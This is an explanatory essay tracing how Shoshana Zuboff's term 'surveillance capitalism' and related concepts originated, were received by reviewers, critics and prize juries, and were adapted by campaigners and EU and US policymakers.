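# How Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" spread through technology policy and AI debates

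## What Zuboff's terms mean and where they came from

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material and sells predictions of behavior made from it. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has written about computers, work and business since *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which came out in German in 2018 and in English in 2019, made the phrase widely known. Journalists, campaigners, legislators and people who argue about AI have since used it, though not always in Zuboff's sense.

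### From a search log to a prediction for sale

Zuboff's theory starts with Google's history, which she recounts in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, a January 2019 article in the journal New Labor Forum. In her account, Google's search engine recorded what people typed and clicked. The company first treated these logs as waste, then used them to improve the search engine, so whatever value users created came back to them as better results. Zuboff calls this loop the behavioral value reinvestment cycle, and it left nothing over to sell. In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors pressed Google for revenue, and the company also began using the logs to match ads to searches more closely.

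Behavioral surplus is the behavioral data a company collects beyond what it needs to provide or improve its service. Machine-learning systems turn this surplus into prediction products, which are estimates of what a person or group will do. Businesses buy these products in what Zuboff calls behavioral futures markets, the first of which was online advertising. Zuboff sees users as the source of the raw material for these products, not as the customers or, in the familiar line, the product.

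The definition of surplus is imprecise because it depends on what counts as the service. A company that describes personalized ads as a feature of its service can claim to have almost no surplus.

An example with invented numbers shows where the money comes from. An advertiser bids $2 for each click on its ad. At a predicted click rate of 1%, 1,000 displays should bring 10 clicks, so they are worth $20. Now suppose the company that owns the ad space has records of what its users searched for and read last month, and with their help it finds viewers who click at 3%. The same 1,000 displays bring 30 clicks and are worth $60. Expected revenue is just

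displays × click rate × bid

and the behavioral data raise the middle term. Neither the ad nor the bid has changed, so the extra $40 is what the data were worth to the seller.

The advertiser in this example pays for clicks and never receives a forecast. Zuboff's description of the product as a prediction is an interpretation, but a reasonable one, because the forecast makes one block of displays worth three times as much as another.

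Zuboff cites the growth in Google's revenue, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, as evidence of how much the discovery was worth. But Google was also gaining users in those years, so the total doesn't show how much of the growth came from behavioral surplus.

### Why better prediction leads to steering

More data make for better predictions, so companies compete first on volume. When volume stops giving them an edge, they look for more varied data, and Zuboff lists sources such as cars, beds, refrigerators, tone of voice and eye movements. When variety also reaches its limits, she argues, companies discover that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. She calls the techniques for doing so "economies of action."

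Suppose the company in the invented advertiser example can raise the click rate from 3% to 4% by showing the ad late in the evening, when people are tired. The 1,000 displays are now worth $80 instead of $60. The company earns $2 per click whether it predicted the click or caused it, so a business that sells forecasts always has a reason to help them come true.

Some of Zuboff's cases go well beyond advertising. The academic paper *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015) takes one from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian had suggested that when a borrower stops making car payments, the lender could have the car's monitoring system keep it from starting. He offered this as a new kind of contract that better monitoring makes possible. Zuboff called it an "un-contract", because a machine now enforces what used to depend on trust and law. The 2019 article adds the phone game Pokémon Go, which led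 players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

Much of the article's evidence on how well steering works consists of people in the business describing what they are trying to do. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for instance, said that the technology can make people do things, even if it's only five percent of them. Such statements support the claim about motive but don't measure the effect, and critics of the book have emphasized that difference.

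### Instrumentarian power

Zuboff calls the resulting form of power "instrumentarian power," the power to steer people's behavior toward others' ends through networked devices, without violence or ideology. The word comes both from the instruments that record behavior and act on it, such as phones, sensors and connected appliances, and from the way the companies that run them treat people as instruments of somebody else's profit.

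By 2019 many critics were calling Google and Facebook "digital totalitarianism" or comparing them to Orwell's Big Brother. Zuboff thinks the comparison hinders resistance because it leads people to look for the wrong thing. A totalitarian state uses doctrine and terror to control its subjects' inner lives, so a citizen who obeys in public but doubts in private is still a problem for it. An instrumentarian company has no doctrine to teach and is indifferent to what people believe, as long as it can observe their behavior and that behavior goes in a profitable direction. In the advertising example, the click is worth $2 whatever the person's reason for clicking, and even if they clicked by accident.

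Zuboff traces this "radical indifference" to the behaviorism of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied observable behavior and left out inner life. She replaces Big Brother with Big Other, her term for the whole apparatus of connected devices that records and shapes people's behavior.

One of the positions built into Zuboff's vocabulary, and easily lost when others adopt it, is that technology does not cause surveillance capitalism. She says that surveillance capitalism depends on algorithms and sensors but is not the same thing as either, and that one can easily imagine a digital world without it. When Google's Eric Schmidt explained in 2009 that search engines retain information for some time, she replied that it is surveillance capitalism, not search engines, that retains it.

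Zuboff's other position is that privacy has been redistributed rather than eroded, because a few companies have taken from people the right to decide what to disclose. If so, stricter consent forms would not be enough. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff called for laws that go beyond privacy and antitrust and deal directly with the mechanisms of surveillance capitalism.

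### Where the vocabulary came from

The terms took shape over about five years, and the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published much of the early work. *Recent Articles*, a dated list on Zuboff's website, goes back to an essay in that paper from 25 June 2013, whose summary line describes the individual as "a mere provider of data". On 30 April 2014 the paper ran Zuboff's *Dark Google* (2014), about the rise of "a new absolute power". The phrase "surveillance capitalism" first appears in the list with an essay from 15 September 2014, whose summary line ends "Against the Surveillance Capitalism of 'Big Data'".

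In 2014, "surveillance capitalism" was apparently not yet Zuboff's name for the whole project. Elevate's *Shoshana Zuboff* (2014), which announced a talk at an Austrian festival that October, listed a new Zuboff book, planned for 2015, titled *The Summons: Our Fight for the Soul of an Information Civilization*.

Zuboff's academic definition followed in April 2015, in "Big Other". She argued that big data is the foundation of a "new logic of accumulation" rather than a technology, and that this logic aims to predict and modify human behavior to gain revenue and market control. She uses "logic of accumulation" to mean the mostly unspoken rules that determine how the firms of an era make their profits, what they measure, and whom they value.

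Steering behavior was therefore part of the idea from early on, but Zuboff's terms changed. The 2015 paper calls the captured data "surveillance assets", a term that the 2019 article equates with behavioral surplus. Zuboff first used "Big Other" as the name for the new power. By 2019 she called that power "instrumentarianism" and used "Big Other" for the machinery.

Campus Verlag published Bernhard Schmid's German translation of Zuboff's book, *Das Zeitalter des Überwachungskapitalismus*, in October 2018, before the English editions came out in January 2019. Between the two, the German monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik published Zuboff's article *Der dressierte Mensch* (2018), in which she wrote that she had given Überwachungskapitalismus its name.

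The term "surveillance capitalism" was in print eleven weeks before Zuboff's September 2014 essay. The American socialist magazine Monthly Review used it in the title of an article by the sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the media scholar Robert McChesney, in its July-August 2014 issue, published on 1 July. The Harvard Gazette and a column in The Economist both say that Zuboff coined the term in 2014, which is the year she first used it.

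The two uses have different meanings. In *Surveillance Capitalism*, Foster and McChesney start from the argument that American industry after 1945 could produce more than it could profitably sell. In their account, marketing and military spending absorbed the excess, as did finance from the 1970s. All three required surveillance, with marketers watching shoppers, lenders watching borrowers, and the state watching its enemies and dissenters.

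Much of the article is about the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and their contractors. Its main corporate example is Acxiom, a data broker that kept about 1,500 data points on each of more than 200 million Americans. From September 2001, Acxiom worked with the FBI and the Pentagon on sharing data. The phrase "surveillance capitalism" appears only three times in the body of the article, and Foster and McChesney never define it.

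They see continuity since the Second World War, while Zuboff sees a break around 2001. She contrasts surveillance capitalism with the old industrial firm, which needed the public as workers and customers and so had to give something back. In "Big Other" she compares the three top Detroit automakers of 1990, which had 1.2 million employees and $250 billion in revenue, with the three top Silicon Valley companies of 2014, which had 137,000 employees and $247 billion in revenue. She also holds that Washington lost interest in privacy law and became friendlier to commercial surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though she treats the state as a contributor to the change rather than its main cause.

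The word "surplus" can confuse anyone who reads both Monthly Review and Zuboff, because Monthly Review uses it to mean output that the economy struggles to absorb, while Zuboff uses it to mean data.

Foster and McChesney's account still overlaps considerably with Zuboff's. They also write that surveillance of the population is the major means of making money on the internet, and they describe advertisers who can pinpoint a single person. They disagree with her about the cause, and therefore about the remedy. They want the digital revolution demilitarized and the American empire gone, while Zuboff wants democratic law to tame or outlaw one rogue variety of capitalism. Legislators would probably find her version easier to use.

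Four years later, in Monthly Review's *June 2018 (Volume 70, Number 2)* (2018), the magazine's editors complained that Zuboff had taken up the term in 2015 "without attribution" and had separated it from class and the military. Their date is slightly late, since her essay appeared in September 2014, but they have the better case for having used the term before she did. The dates don't show that she had read the July article, though, and two people could easily have come up with the phrase independently in the year after Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency. The editors also conceded that Zuboff's meaning had become the predominant one, which is stronger evidence coming from critics than it would be from an admirer.

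### Four grades of uptake

Zuboff told the Harvard Gazette that the change in public opinion she hopes for "begins with the power of naming". She also calls for new laws and competing companies. Since she treats naming as a first step, it matters how far the adoption of her term went in each case. Four things are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Grade of uptake | What happens | Evidence it needs |
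| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the word | Someone writes or says one of the terms | A dated text or recording that contains it |
| Citation | Someone names Zuboff or one of her works as the source | A reference, a quotation or a spoken credit |
| Acceptance of the argument | Someone adopts the claim behind the term, such as the claim that selling predictions gives companies a motive to steer behavior | A passage that restates the claim and relies on it |
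| Effect on a decision | A legislature, regulator, court or company acts differently because of the argument | A record that connects the argument to the decision, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have gone another way |

These can occur separately. A reviewer can cite Zuboff to reject her argument, and an official can accept the argument but avoid the phrase because it sounds anti-capitalist. Use of the phrase alone is weak evidence even of her influence, since a writer on military contractors may have taken it from Monthly Review.

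An effect on a decision is the hardest to establish, because a law can resemble Zuboff's program without being influenced by it. *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas's essay in New Left Review, mentions two laws on personal data that came out of the same years of public alarm: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Both regulate practices that Zuboff describes, and legislators passed both before *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* was published in any language. Her newspaper essays were in print by then and could have influenced either law, but showing that would require a document from the drafting or the debates.

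## How the press, book lists and prizes spread the terms

PublicAffairs released the 704-page American edition of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* on 15 January 2019. It is hard to know how many people who use its title phrase have read it, but writers soon assumed that more people knew the phrase than had read the book. In August 2020 the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow told readers in a Twitter thread, reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), that they had "probably heard" Zuboff's term and had "perhaps" read the paper or the book behind it.

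### Reviewers praised the name

The press covered the book immediately. A master's thesis by Dufva (2022), *In Dialogue with The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, lists coverage in the Wall Street Journal on 14 January, the Guardian on 20 January and 2 February, and the Washington Post on 24 January. The Intercept, an American news site, hosted a discussion between Zuboff and its correspondent Naomi Klein.

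Several reviewers valued Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* above all for its vocabulary. Frank Rose wrote in the Wall Street Journal that its major contribution was "to give a name to what's happening", a line that PublicAffairs reprints on its page for the book. The novelist Zadie Smith found it hard to take seriously any young activist who was not at least familiar with Zuboff's "central ideas". Readers could learn the name and the central ideas without reading much of the 704-page book.

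Hugo Rifkind of The Times called Zuboff's book "Das Kapital of the digital age", and Smith and the Irish critic Fintan O'Toole made the same comparison. Sam Biddle of The Intercept added a comparison to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides that helped start the modern environmental movement. Biddle thought Zuboff had exposed a poison, as Carson did, and supplied a framework for understanding it, as Marx did.

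The comparison with Carson suits Zuboff's purpose, since she wanted public alarm to lead to laws. But comparing the book to Marx's *Capital* gives people who have not read it the wrong idea of its main argument. As Dufva shows, Zuboff does not criticize capitalism in general and wants to save it from one of its forms.

Publishers also left out criticism when they quoted reviews. John Thornhill of the Financial Times tried out five adjectives, "groundbreaking, magisterial, alarming, alarmist, preposterous", before settling on "unmissable". The quotation at the top of the American publisher's page stops at "alarming". In an admiring New York Times review, which Business Standard reprinted as *The art of tech poaching*, Jennifer Szalai called an extended passage that casts technology executives as Spanish conquistadors "frankly ridiculous". The extracts on both publishers' pages omit that remark.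 This is ordinary practice in publishing, but it means the quotations people are most likely to see overstate how far the reviewers agreed.

By 2020 journalists were using the phrase in a looser sense. Introducing an interview with Doctorow, CJR's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism* (2020) credited Zuboff and described a corporate power built on digital surveillance and fueled by advertising. This description is accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out the sale of predictions and the motive to steer people's behavior. That July, Taylor Owen, host of the podcast Machines Like Us, said that Zuboff's theory had "sort of become gospel". He, by contrast, summarized it as companies using data to control people, who might then buy a product, vote for a candidate or join an extremist group. A clip followed in which Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, spoke of a "mind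 control machine".

### Zuboff's essays and *The Social Dilemma*

Zuboff's own newspaper essays leaned toward the stronger version. The New York Times published "You Are Now Remotely Controlled" on 24 January 2020 and "The Coup We Are Not Talking About" a year later. In the second, she argued that the companies had carried out an "epistemic coup", meaning that they had seized control over what can be known about people and who gets to know it. Neither headline contains any of her three best-known terms.

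Jeff Orlowski's film *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released in September 2020, mixes interviews with acted scenes about a family. Zuboff is interviewed, but most of the attention goes to former technology insiders. In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, Loeb describes these insiders as the film's supposed good news and points out that many of them had built the platforms they were now warning about.

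In the acted scenes of *The Social Dilemma*, three men at a control panel try to keep a family's son on his phone, and at one point they get a girl he likes to interact with him. Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* objects that none of this works that way, and calls the idea that social media advertising can control people "dead wrong".

The scenes also depart from Zuboff's account, in which the companies are indifferent to any particular boy and make money if the average click rate rises a little across millions of people. Orlowski's operators study one teenager and want his attention. He may have chosen puppeteers because a market in predictions is hard to film, but viewers who learned the idea from those scenes learned the part of the theory with the weakest evidence.

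### What the prizes and lists record

The main prize honors for Zuboff's book were two places on shortlists. McKinsey's *For your reading list* (2019) includes it among the six books shortlisted for the 2019 Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year. Saint Mary's College reported that the winner was Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women*, about data that treat men as the default human being. In May 2020, Profile Books announced in *Shoshana Zuboff on the Orwell Prize shortlist* (2020) that the book had been shortlisted for that year's Orwell Prize.

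In *The Best Business Books of 2019* (Roell, 2019), Andrew Hill, who helped found the business prize, explained how the judges choose. Publishers submit well over 400 titles, and the judges look for the most compelling and enjoyable book that offers insights into business. They also want the six finalists to be reasonably representative of the field. One aim is to pick out reading for busy people such as the clients of McKinsey, the consulting firm that then sponsored the prize. So Zuboff's book, which attacks Google's business model, reached executives with McKinsey's name attached. Hill called the book "unmissably large", and Sophie Roell, the interviewer, admitted she had presumed from the title that its author was an activist.

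The judges' longlist of sixteen also included Tyler Cowen's *Big Business: A Love Letter to an American Anti-Hero*, whose argument conflicts with Zuboff's, so a place on the list was not an endorsement. The Orwell judges came closer to taking a position. They wrote that people had "unwittingly" given up freedoms and handed vast power to technology corporations, and they credited the book with shaping a change in thinking. They shared Zuboff's alarm but didn't mention predictions or the market for them.

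A page on Zuboff's website, Shoshana Zuboff's *End-of-Year Honors*, names 21 more. It includes the New York Times list of 100 notable books, TIME's 100 must-read books and the Financial Times list of the year's best, all of which the publications' editors compile. Several of the others come down to one person:

- The Guardian "Writers' Choice" is the novelist Elif Shafak's pick, and Shafak also chose the book for the New Statesman.
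- The New Yorker entry, according to the American publisher, is the choice of the staff writer Jia Tolentino.
- In its staff recommendations, Fortune (2019) has one paragraph on the book, by the senior writer Robert Hackett.
- Barack Obama's list of favorite books of 2019 is his own.

Two other entries, Omidyar Network's "10 Storytellers of 2019" and Medium's "10 Storytellers Who Informed Our Outlook on Tech 2019", look like the same list counted twice.

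Obama's choice is the most interesting, because Zuboff argues in the book that Google's closeness to his administration helped protect the company from regulation. He may have accepted the criticism or only admired the book; the list doesn't show which. The mix of praise and criticism is clearer at the London School of Economics. Its editors' list of the ten best books of 2019 is among Zuboff's 21 honors, but in November of that year the school's review blog had published Sam DiBella's verdict that the book was "a bad call to arms".

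All this is good evidence that editors and prominent readers noticed the book and expected others to want to know about it. On the scale of uptake it counts as citation, except for the Orwell judges' sentence, which goes somewhat further.

### How often people use each term

The best dated count of the term's use comes from scholarship. For *Mapping the literature on surveillance capitalism* (2025), Pizzul and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science in early December 2023 for works with "surveillance capitalism" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 486 after removing duplicates. Few dated from before 2019, and the yearly number then grew steadily until 2022.

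The timing fits both the book's publication and the pandemic, when governments and technology companies built new systems for tracking people. Pizzul and colleagues mention both. They also show that scholars relied more on Zuboff's 2015 paper, which had 1,413 citations, than on Foster and McChesney's earlier article in Monthly Review, which had 85. The true gap is probably wider, since neither database includes Zuboff's book.

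The search covered only the phrase "surveillance capitalism", so it can't directly show whether "behavioral surplus" and "instrumentarian power" lagged behind. The keywords of the 486 works provide indirect evidence. The ten most common range from "surveillance", with 42 occurrences, to "human rights", with 12, and neither of Zuboff's other terms is among them. So even among scholars who had adopted her main phrase, no more than about a dozen listed either of the others as a keyword, though they may have used them in the text.

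The American publisher's page for the book carries 25 extended endorsements, and none contains "behavioral surplus" or any form of "instrumentarian". This is weak evidence on its own, because blurbs favor short and familiar words. Together with the keywords, it makes it likely that "surveillance capitalism" spread much more widely than the other two terms. Finding out how much more widely would take a search for all three in the same newspapers over the same years.

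On their pages for Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the British publisher calls the book a Sunday Times top ten bestseller and the American publisher calls it an international bestseller. Neither description includes the number of copies sold or the number of translations.

"Surveillance capitalism" was likely to spread further than Zuboff's other terms because it joins two familiar words, so a reader can guess roughly what it means. "Behavioral surplus" needs a definition, and "instrumentarian" is an unfamiliar word. But readers tend to guess that "surveillance capitalism" means "companies spying on people for money", which is closer to Foster and McChesney's sense than to Zuboff's.

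### What the critics objected to

Morgan (2019), in *Shoshana Zuboff's The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, says Zuboff's book was first hailed as a masterpiece and then criticized. The praise and the criticism overlapped almost entirely. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov published the best-known attack in the American magazine The Baffler on 4 February 2019, less than three weeks after the book came out.

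In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Morozov (2019) praised Zuboff's early newspaper articles as remarkably prescient but argued that she stressed surveillance at the expense of capitalism. Anyone unwilling to talk about capitalism, he wrote, had "better keep quiet about surveillance capitalism". He concluded that the resistance she calls for would not win until people understood that both the older managerial economy and the new one were capitalism. Holmes (2019), discussing James Bridle's review of Zuboff's book, welcomed Morozov's essay for bringing in the Marxist analyses that she had left out.

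In *The logic of capital online*, Choonara (2019) accepted that Zuboff had identified a central feature of the present economy but denied that this amounted to a new economic order. DiBella (2019) pointed out that companies were using company towns, scrip and union-busting to shape behavior long before Google.

Zuboff can reply that her mechanism is narrower than manipulation in general. A mine owner who ran a company town wanted obedient miners, while an advertising platform can profit from steering people toward whatever its customers sell. Her diagnosis therefore identifies a specific trade that a legislature could ban without abolishing private enterprise. This doesn't fully answer Morozov, though. The investors who pressed Google for revenue in 2001 would still want revenue after a ban, and her theory offers little basis for predicting where the company would look for it next.

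Zuboff also drew objections from outside the left. A reviewer in The New Atlantis complained that she largely ignored the benefits that big technology companies have brought.

Doctorow accepted that surveillance capitalism is "a real, serious, urgent problem" but rejected Zuboff's account of its power. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argued that she had believed the companies' boasts about persuasion. He thought their power came from monopoly, and did not think that big data had produced "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners". If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, he argued, people believe them because they look nowhere else. When four or five firms run an industry, they can agree on the policy they want and pay for it. He also pointed to lock-in. Because Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run, the Chinese government could order it to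 remove privacy tools.

Zuboff can concede much of this. In the invented advertising example, timing the ad for tired people brought only ten more clicks per 1,000 displays, and 960 displays still got no click. Even a small average effect gives a company a motive to steer people, and Doctorow's ridicule doesn't refute that. It does count against Zuboff's larger claims about the loss of free will, which need a much stronger effect.

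The security expert Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, thought that Zuboff was right about surveillance and Doctorow was right about monopoly. Zuboff later gave economic concentration a larger place in her theory. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (Zuboff, 2022), she wrote that oligopoly in the economy "shades into oligarchy" in society, and she traced both to the same economic operations. They still disagree about what competition would do. Five smaller advertising companies would each still earn more by predicting clicks better, so breaking up Google might spread surveillance across more companies instead of reducing it. Doctorow expects people to leave firms that treat them badly once they have somewhere to go.

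In May 2026, Doctorow still blamed monopoly, describing the AI investment bubble as the latest of several swindles by monopolists who need to impress investors (Doctorow, 2026). In another post that year, he put monopoly first among the conditions for surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price each customer pays. But he now attributes more of the harm to surveillance. *Unpermissioned research* describes a company that tells fast-food restaurants when a customer has just been paid, so that they can charge more for breakfast, and ride-hailing firms that calculate the lowest wage a driver will accept. Both practices require a good prediction of what a person will put up with, which is half of Zuboff's theory, but they don't require changing anyone's mind.

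Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, extended the complaint about boasting to technology criticism in general. His 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong" popularized the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats sellers' inflated claims as warnings. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, introduces criti-hype as a kind of doom that Vice's own journalists were often fond of. The danger in Zuboff's case is that a platform's sales staff could use a Harvard professor's warning that the platform can shape behavior as a strong endorsement.

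The charge is strong where Zuboff relies on executives' descriptions of their own products. It is weaker against her account of search advertising, where both the revenue and the data collection were real. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a later essay in which Vinsel criticizes scholars for chasing hyped technologies that few people use yet instead of studying present harms. That criticism also fits some parts of Zuboff's book better than others. Online advertising was already widely used in 2019, but some of the emotion-reading devices she describes were arguably hyped and little used.

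DiBella called the book a decent history but feared that it would paralyze readers, because Zuboff defends the sovereign individual and says little about how individuals might organize. He found few examples of resistance in it apart from a legal case in Spain and some art projects. He thought it should have included San Francisco's ordinance against facial recognition and the Google employees whose walkouts stopped the company's work with the US military. He also thought the book might serve academics mainly as "a convenient way to refer" to the problem of surveillance, and its title has largely been used that way.

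Zuboff had addressed part of this before DiBella's review appeared. In her January 2019 article on collective action, she recalled that Americans a century ago used their position as workers and customers to outlaw the worst abuses of industry, and she asked whether such methods would be enough this time. In her theory, users are neither workers nor customers of the platforms, so they have less to withhold, which explains the gap in the book but does not fill it.

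The Nation's review, *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, added the case of West Virginia teachers who had resisted Go365, an app that tracked their daily steps. The teachers had acted without Zuboff's vocabulary, and the reviewer used it afterwards to explain what they had been fighting. DiBella's fear is a prediction about people who encounter the vocabulary before they act, so campaigners who adopted it are a better test of that prediction than anything in the text.

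## How campaigners, regulators and lawmakers used the terms

Zuboff took her argument directly to lawmakers. In May 2019 she testified in Ottawa before an international committee of parliamentarians. By the end of that year, according to the Associated Press, she had advised politicians across Europe and North America and given input on several US privacy bills. She had also written a 34-page policy paper for the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives. She later chaired the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group that gave her a lifetime achievement award in 2021. The Global Privacy Assembly, where the world's data protection authorities meet, also honored her that year.

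The House paper had the most direct route to a decision, but the committee's antitrust panel, which received it, was investigating a different question, whether the big technology companies abused their dominance. Zuboff holds that antitrust law alone can't deal with surveillance capitalism. In their October 2020 report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*, the panel's staff recommended separating the platforms from their other lines of business and making rival services work together. Those remedies fit Doctorow's diagnosis of monopoly better than Zuboff's diagnosis.

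Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the UK House of Lords, told AP that Zuboff had "put the language of economics around" an experience everyone recognized, and called her "a rock star". Kidron had led the push for British rules that limit how apps collect children's data. Parliament passed a law requiring those rules in 2018, before the English edition of Zuboff's book came out. So Kidron, like the West Virginia teachers, found the vocabulary useful after she had already acted.

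### Von der Leyen's speech in Berlin

Ursula von der Leyen was the most powerful politician to take up the argument. In November 2019, shortly before becoming president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, she gave the speech honoring Zuboff at the German publisher Axel Springer's annual award ceremony.

The ceremony took place on Thursday 7 November, although Zuboff (2026) dates it to 10 November in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, an essay for the Spanish newspaper El País. Karnitschnig (2019), in *Von der Leyen signals tough approach toward US tech giants*, reported for Politico that von der Leyen had spoken on Thursday, and a blogger had copied that article by Friday 8 November. The day before the ceremony, Zuboff gave a long public lecture, *Surveillance capitalism and democracy* (Zuboff, 2019), which Germany's federal agency for civic education co-published.

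Von der Leyen accepted more of Zuboff's argument than most of the book's reviewers did. She told the audience that platforms care less about what she did yesterday than about what she will do tomorrow, and that "it is all about predicting and influencing my behavior". That restates both halves of Zuboff's theory, prediction and influence. However, speakers at prize ceremonies are expected to be generous to the winner, and the speech did not commit the Commission to anything specific.

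The two women also differed over what the companies had done wrong. Von der Leyen said that Europeans hand over their data voluntarily, "click by click". Karnitschnig reported that Zuboff, accepting the award, called the companies' strategy "thievery" and said that countries must "outlaw the taking of human experience". If people give their data away, the natural remedy is to give them better information and more control, whereas theft calls for a prohibition.

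A summary of the speech by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, lists the remedies proposed that evening, including more digital literacy for "our citizens", rules that make companies treat data responsibly, and European standards for AI, 5G and cloud computing. The summary attributes these proposals to Zuboff, but they are probably von der Leyen's, since they read like a Commission program and none of them would outlaw anything.

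Axel Springer had its own reasons to promote a critic of Google. It publishes newspapers and competes with the platforms for advertising, and Zuboff's 2014 essay "Dark Google" was a response to the company's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner. The company's award does not imply a position on surveillance capitalism, since it went to Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 and Jeff Bezos in 2018, and the company has since chosen Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel.

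### The phrase in a letter about new laws

Döpfner brought Zuboff's work to von der Leyen again in early 2021, quoting it in an open letter that asked her to stop the large platforms from storing sensitive personal data and using it commercially. Her reply, in *Open letter from the President of the European Commission*, is the best evidence of how a senior official used the term while presenting legislation. The month before she received his letter, the Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle content and risk, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest "gatekeeper" companies.

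Von der Leyen wrote that people who register with a platform have no idea what happens to their data, and that this is why Zuboff "talks of 'surveillance capitalism' in her seminal work". This leaves out Zuboff's argument that companies use the data to predict and steer behaviour. In the next sentence von der Leyen turned to *The Social Dilemma* and said that users are the product, a familiar claim that Zuboff rejects. Von der Leyen had described the theory more accurately in Berlin fourteen months earlier.

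Von der Leyen dropped Zuboff's vocabulary when she described the measures, and wrote about profiling and "systemic risk". Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU would have to let people switch off recommendations based on profiling. The Digital Markets Act would stop the largest platforms from automatically merging data from their main service with data from their other services. Both measures restrict how companies use behavioral surplus but don't stop them from collecting it. Döpfner had asked for something closer to a ban on collection.

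### How "capitalism" dropped out

American campaigners and legislators needed a name for something a law could prohibit, and it is hard to write a law against an economic order. They settled on "surveillance advertising", meaning advertising targeted with personal data gathered by tracking. In September 2021 the campaign group Accountable Tech petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to prohibit it as an "unfair method of competition", a phrase from the FTC's statute. The petitioners had to fit the practice into a category the agency could already act on, which Zuboff's theory does not provide.

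The FTC chose a wider term the following year, when it asked for public comment on rules about "commercial surveillance", the business of collecting, analyzing and profiting from information about people. The term covers data brokers that never show anyone an ad. It also leaves out companies' motive to make their predictions come true, which distinguishes Zuboff's account from older complaints about privacy.

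The names that organizations gave their documents, campaigns and laws show roughly where the words went.

| Name | Year | Who chose it | How near it came to law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Surveillance Giants* | 2019 | Amnesty International | Human rights report on Google and Facebook |
| *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* | 2020 | Staff of the House antitrust panel | Recommendations to Congress |
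| Ban Surveillance Advertising | 2021 | A coalition of campaign groups | Public campaign |
| Banning Surveillance Advertising Act | 2022 | Members of the US Congress | Bill, not passed |
| Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking | 2022 | FTC | Request for public comment |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | 2022 | Members of the US Congress | Bill, not passed |
| Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act | 2022 | European Union | Law |

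None of these names contains "capitalism". Human rights campaigners, who want support from people of all politics, left the word out before lawmakers did. It was already missing from the title of Amnesty's November 2019 report, published ten months after Zuboff's book. "Surveillance" lasted longer. It appears in the names of a bill and a request for comment, but not in the names of the two measures that became law.

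Names are a coarse test, because a writer can use a phrase throughout a document without putting it in the title. Von der Leyen's letter also shows that an official could use the full phrase "surveillance capitalism" when explaining a law rather than drafting one. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov, the journalists who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, made the same substitution as the campaigners. Their 2022 ten-point plan, which Zuboff quotes with approval, begins by demanding an end to "the surveillance-for-profit business model".

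AP reported in 2019 that the technology industry's allies dismissed Zuboff's thesis as conspiracy-minded hyperbole and said that consumers willingly trade their data for services that cost them almost nothing. The term "surveillance advertising" avoids the objection to "capitalism" but is still open to this one, since "surveillance" suggests that people haven't agreed to be watched. The term therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether they agreed. The industry's word, "trade", also assumes an answer, because people who don't know what a company collects can hardly have agreed to trade it.

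### Did the vocabulary change any law?

The Commission proposed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, more than two years before anyone had published the phrase "surveillance capitalism", so the regulation can't have originated with the phrase. European regulators were active even earlier. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* opens with a newspaper report from August 2011 about Spain's data protection agency, which had taken up ninety citizens' claims to a "right to be forgotten". In Berlin, von der Leyen named that right and the regulation as the measures the EU should build on. She was continuing an existing policy, and Zuboff's book gave her a new way to explain it.

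The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act are better candidates, because the Commission von der Leyen led proposed both laws thirteen months after she endorsed Zuboff's argument in a November 2019 speech. But the timing doesn't show that the speech was a cause. The Digital Markets Act deals largely with fair competition between companies, which European officials had worried about for years, and von der Leyen's letter citing Zuboff came after the proposals. Showing an effect would require evidence from the drafting, such as an internal paper that uses Zuboff's theory to justify a clause that would otherwise have been weaker.

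Campaigners against surveillance advertising got part of what they wanted in Europe. Zuboff describes a "People's Declaration" in which civil society groups asked the European Parliament to end the practice, and a group of lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic who favored outlawing it. The final Digital Services Act bans ads that target children by profiling them, and ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data such as religion or health. Companies may still profile adults in other ways. This is probably the closest that any term derived from Zuboff's vocabulary has come to a binding prohibition, though "surveillance advertising" describes one practice, and people can use the phrase without accepting her larger theory.

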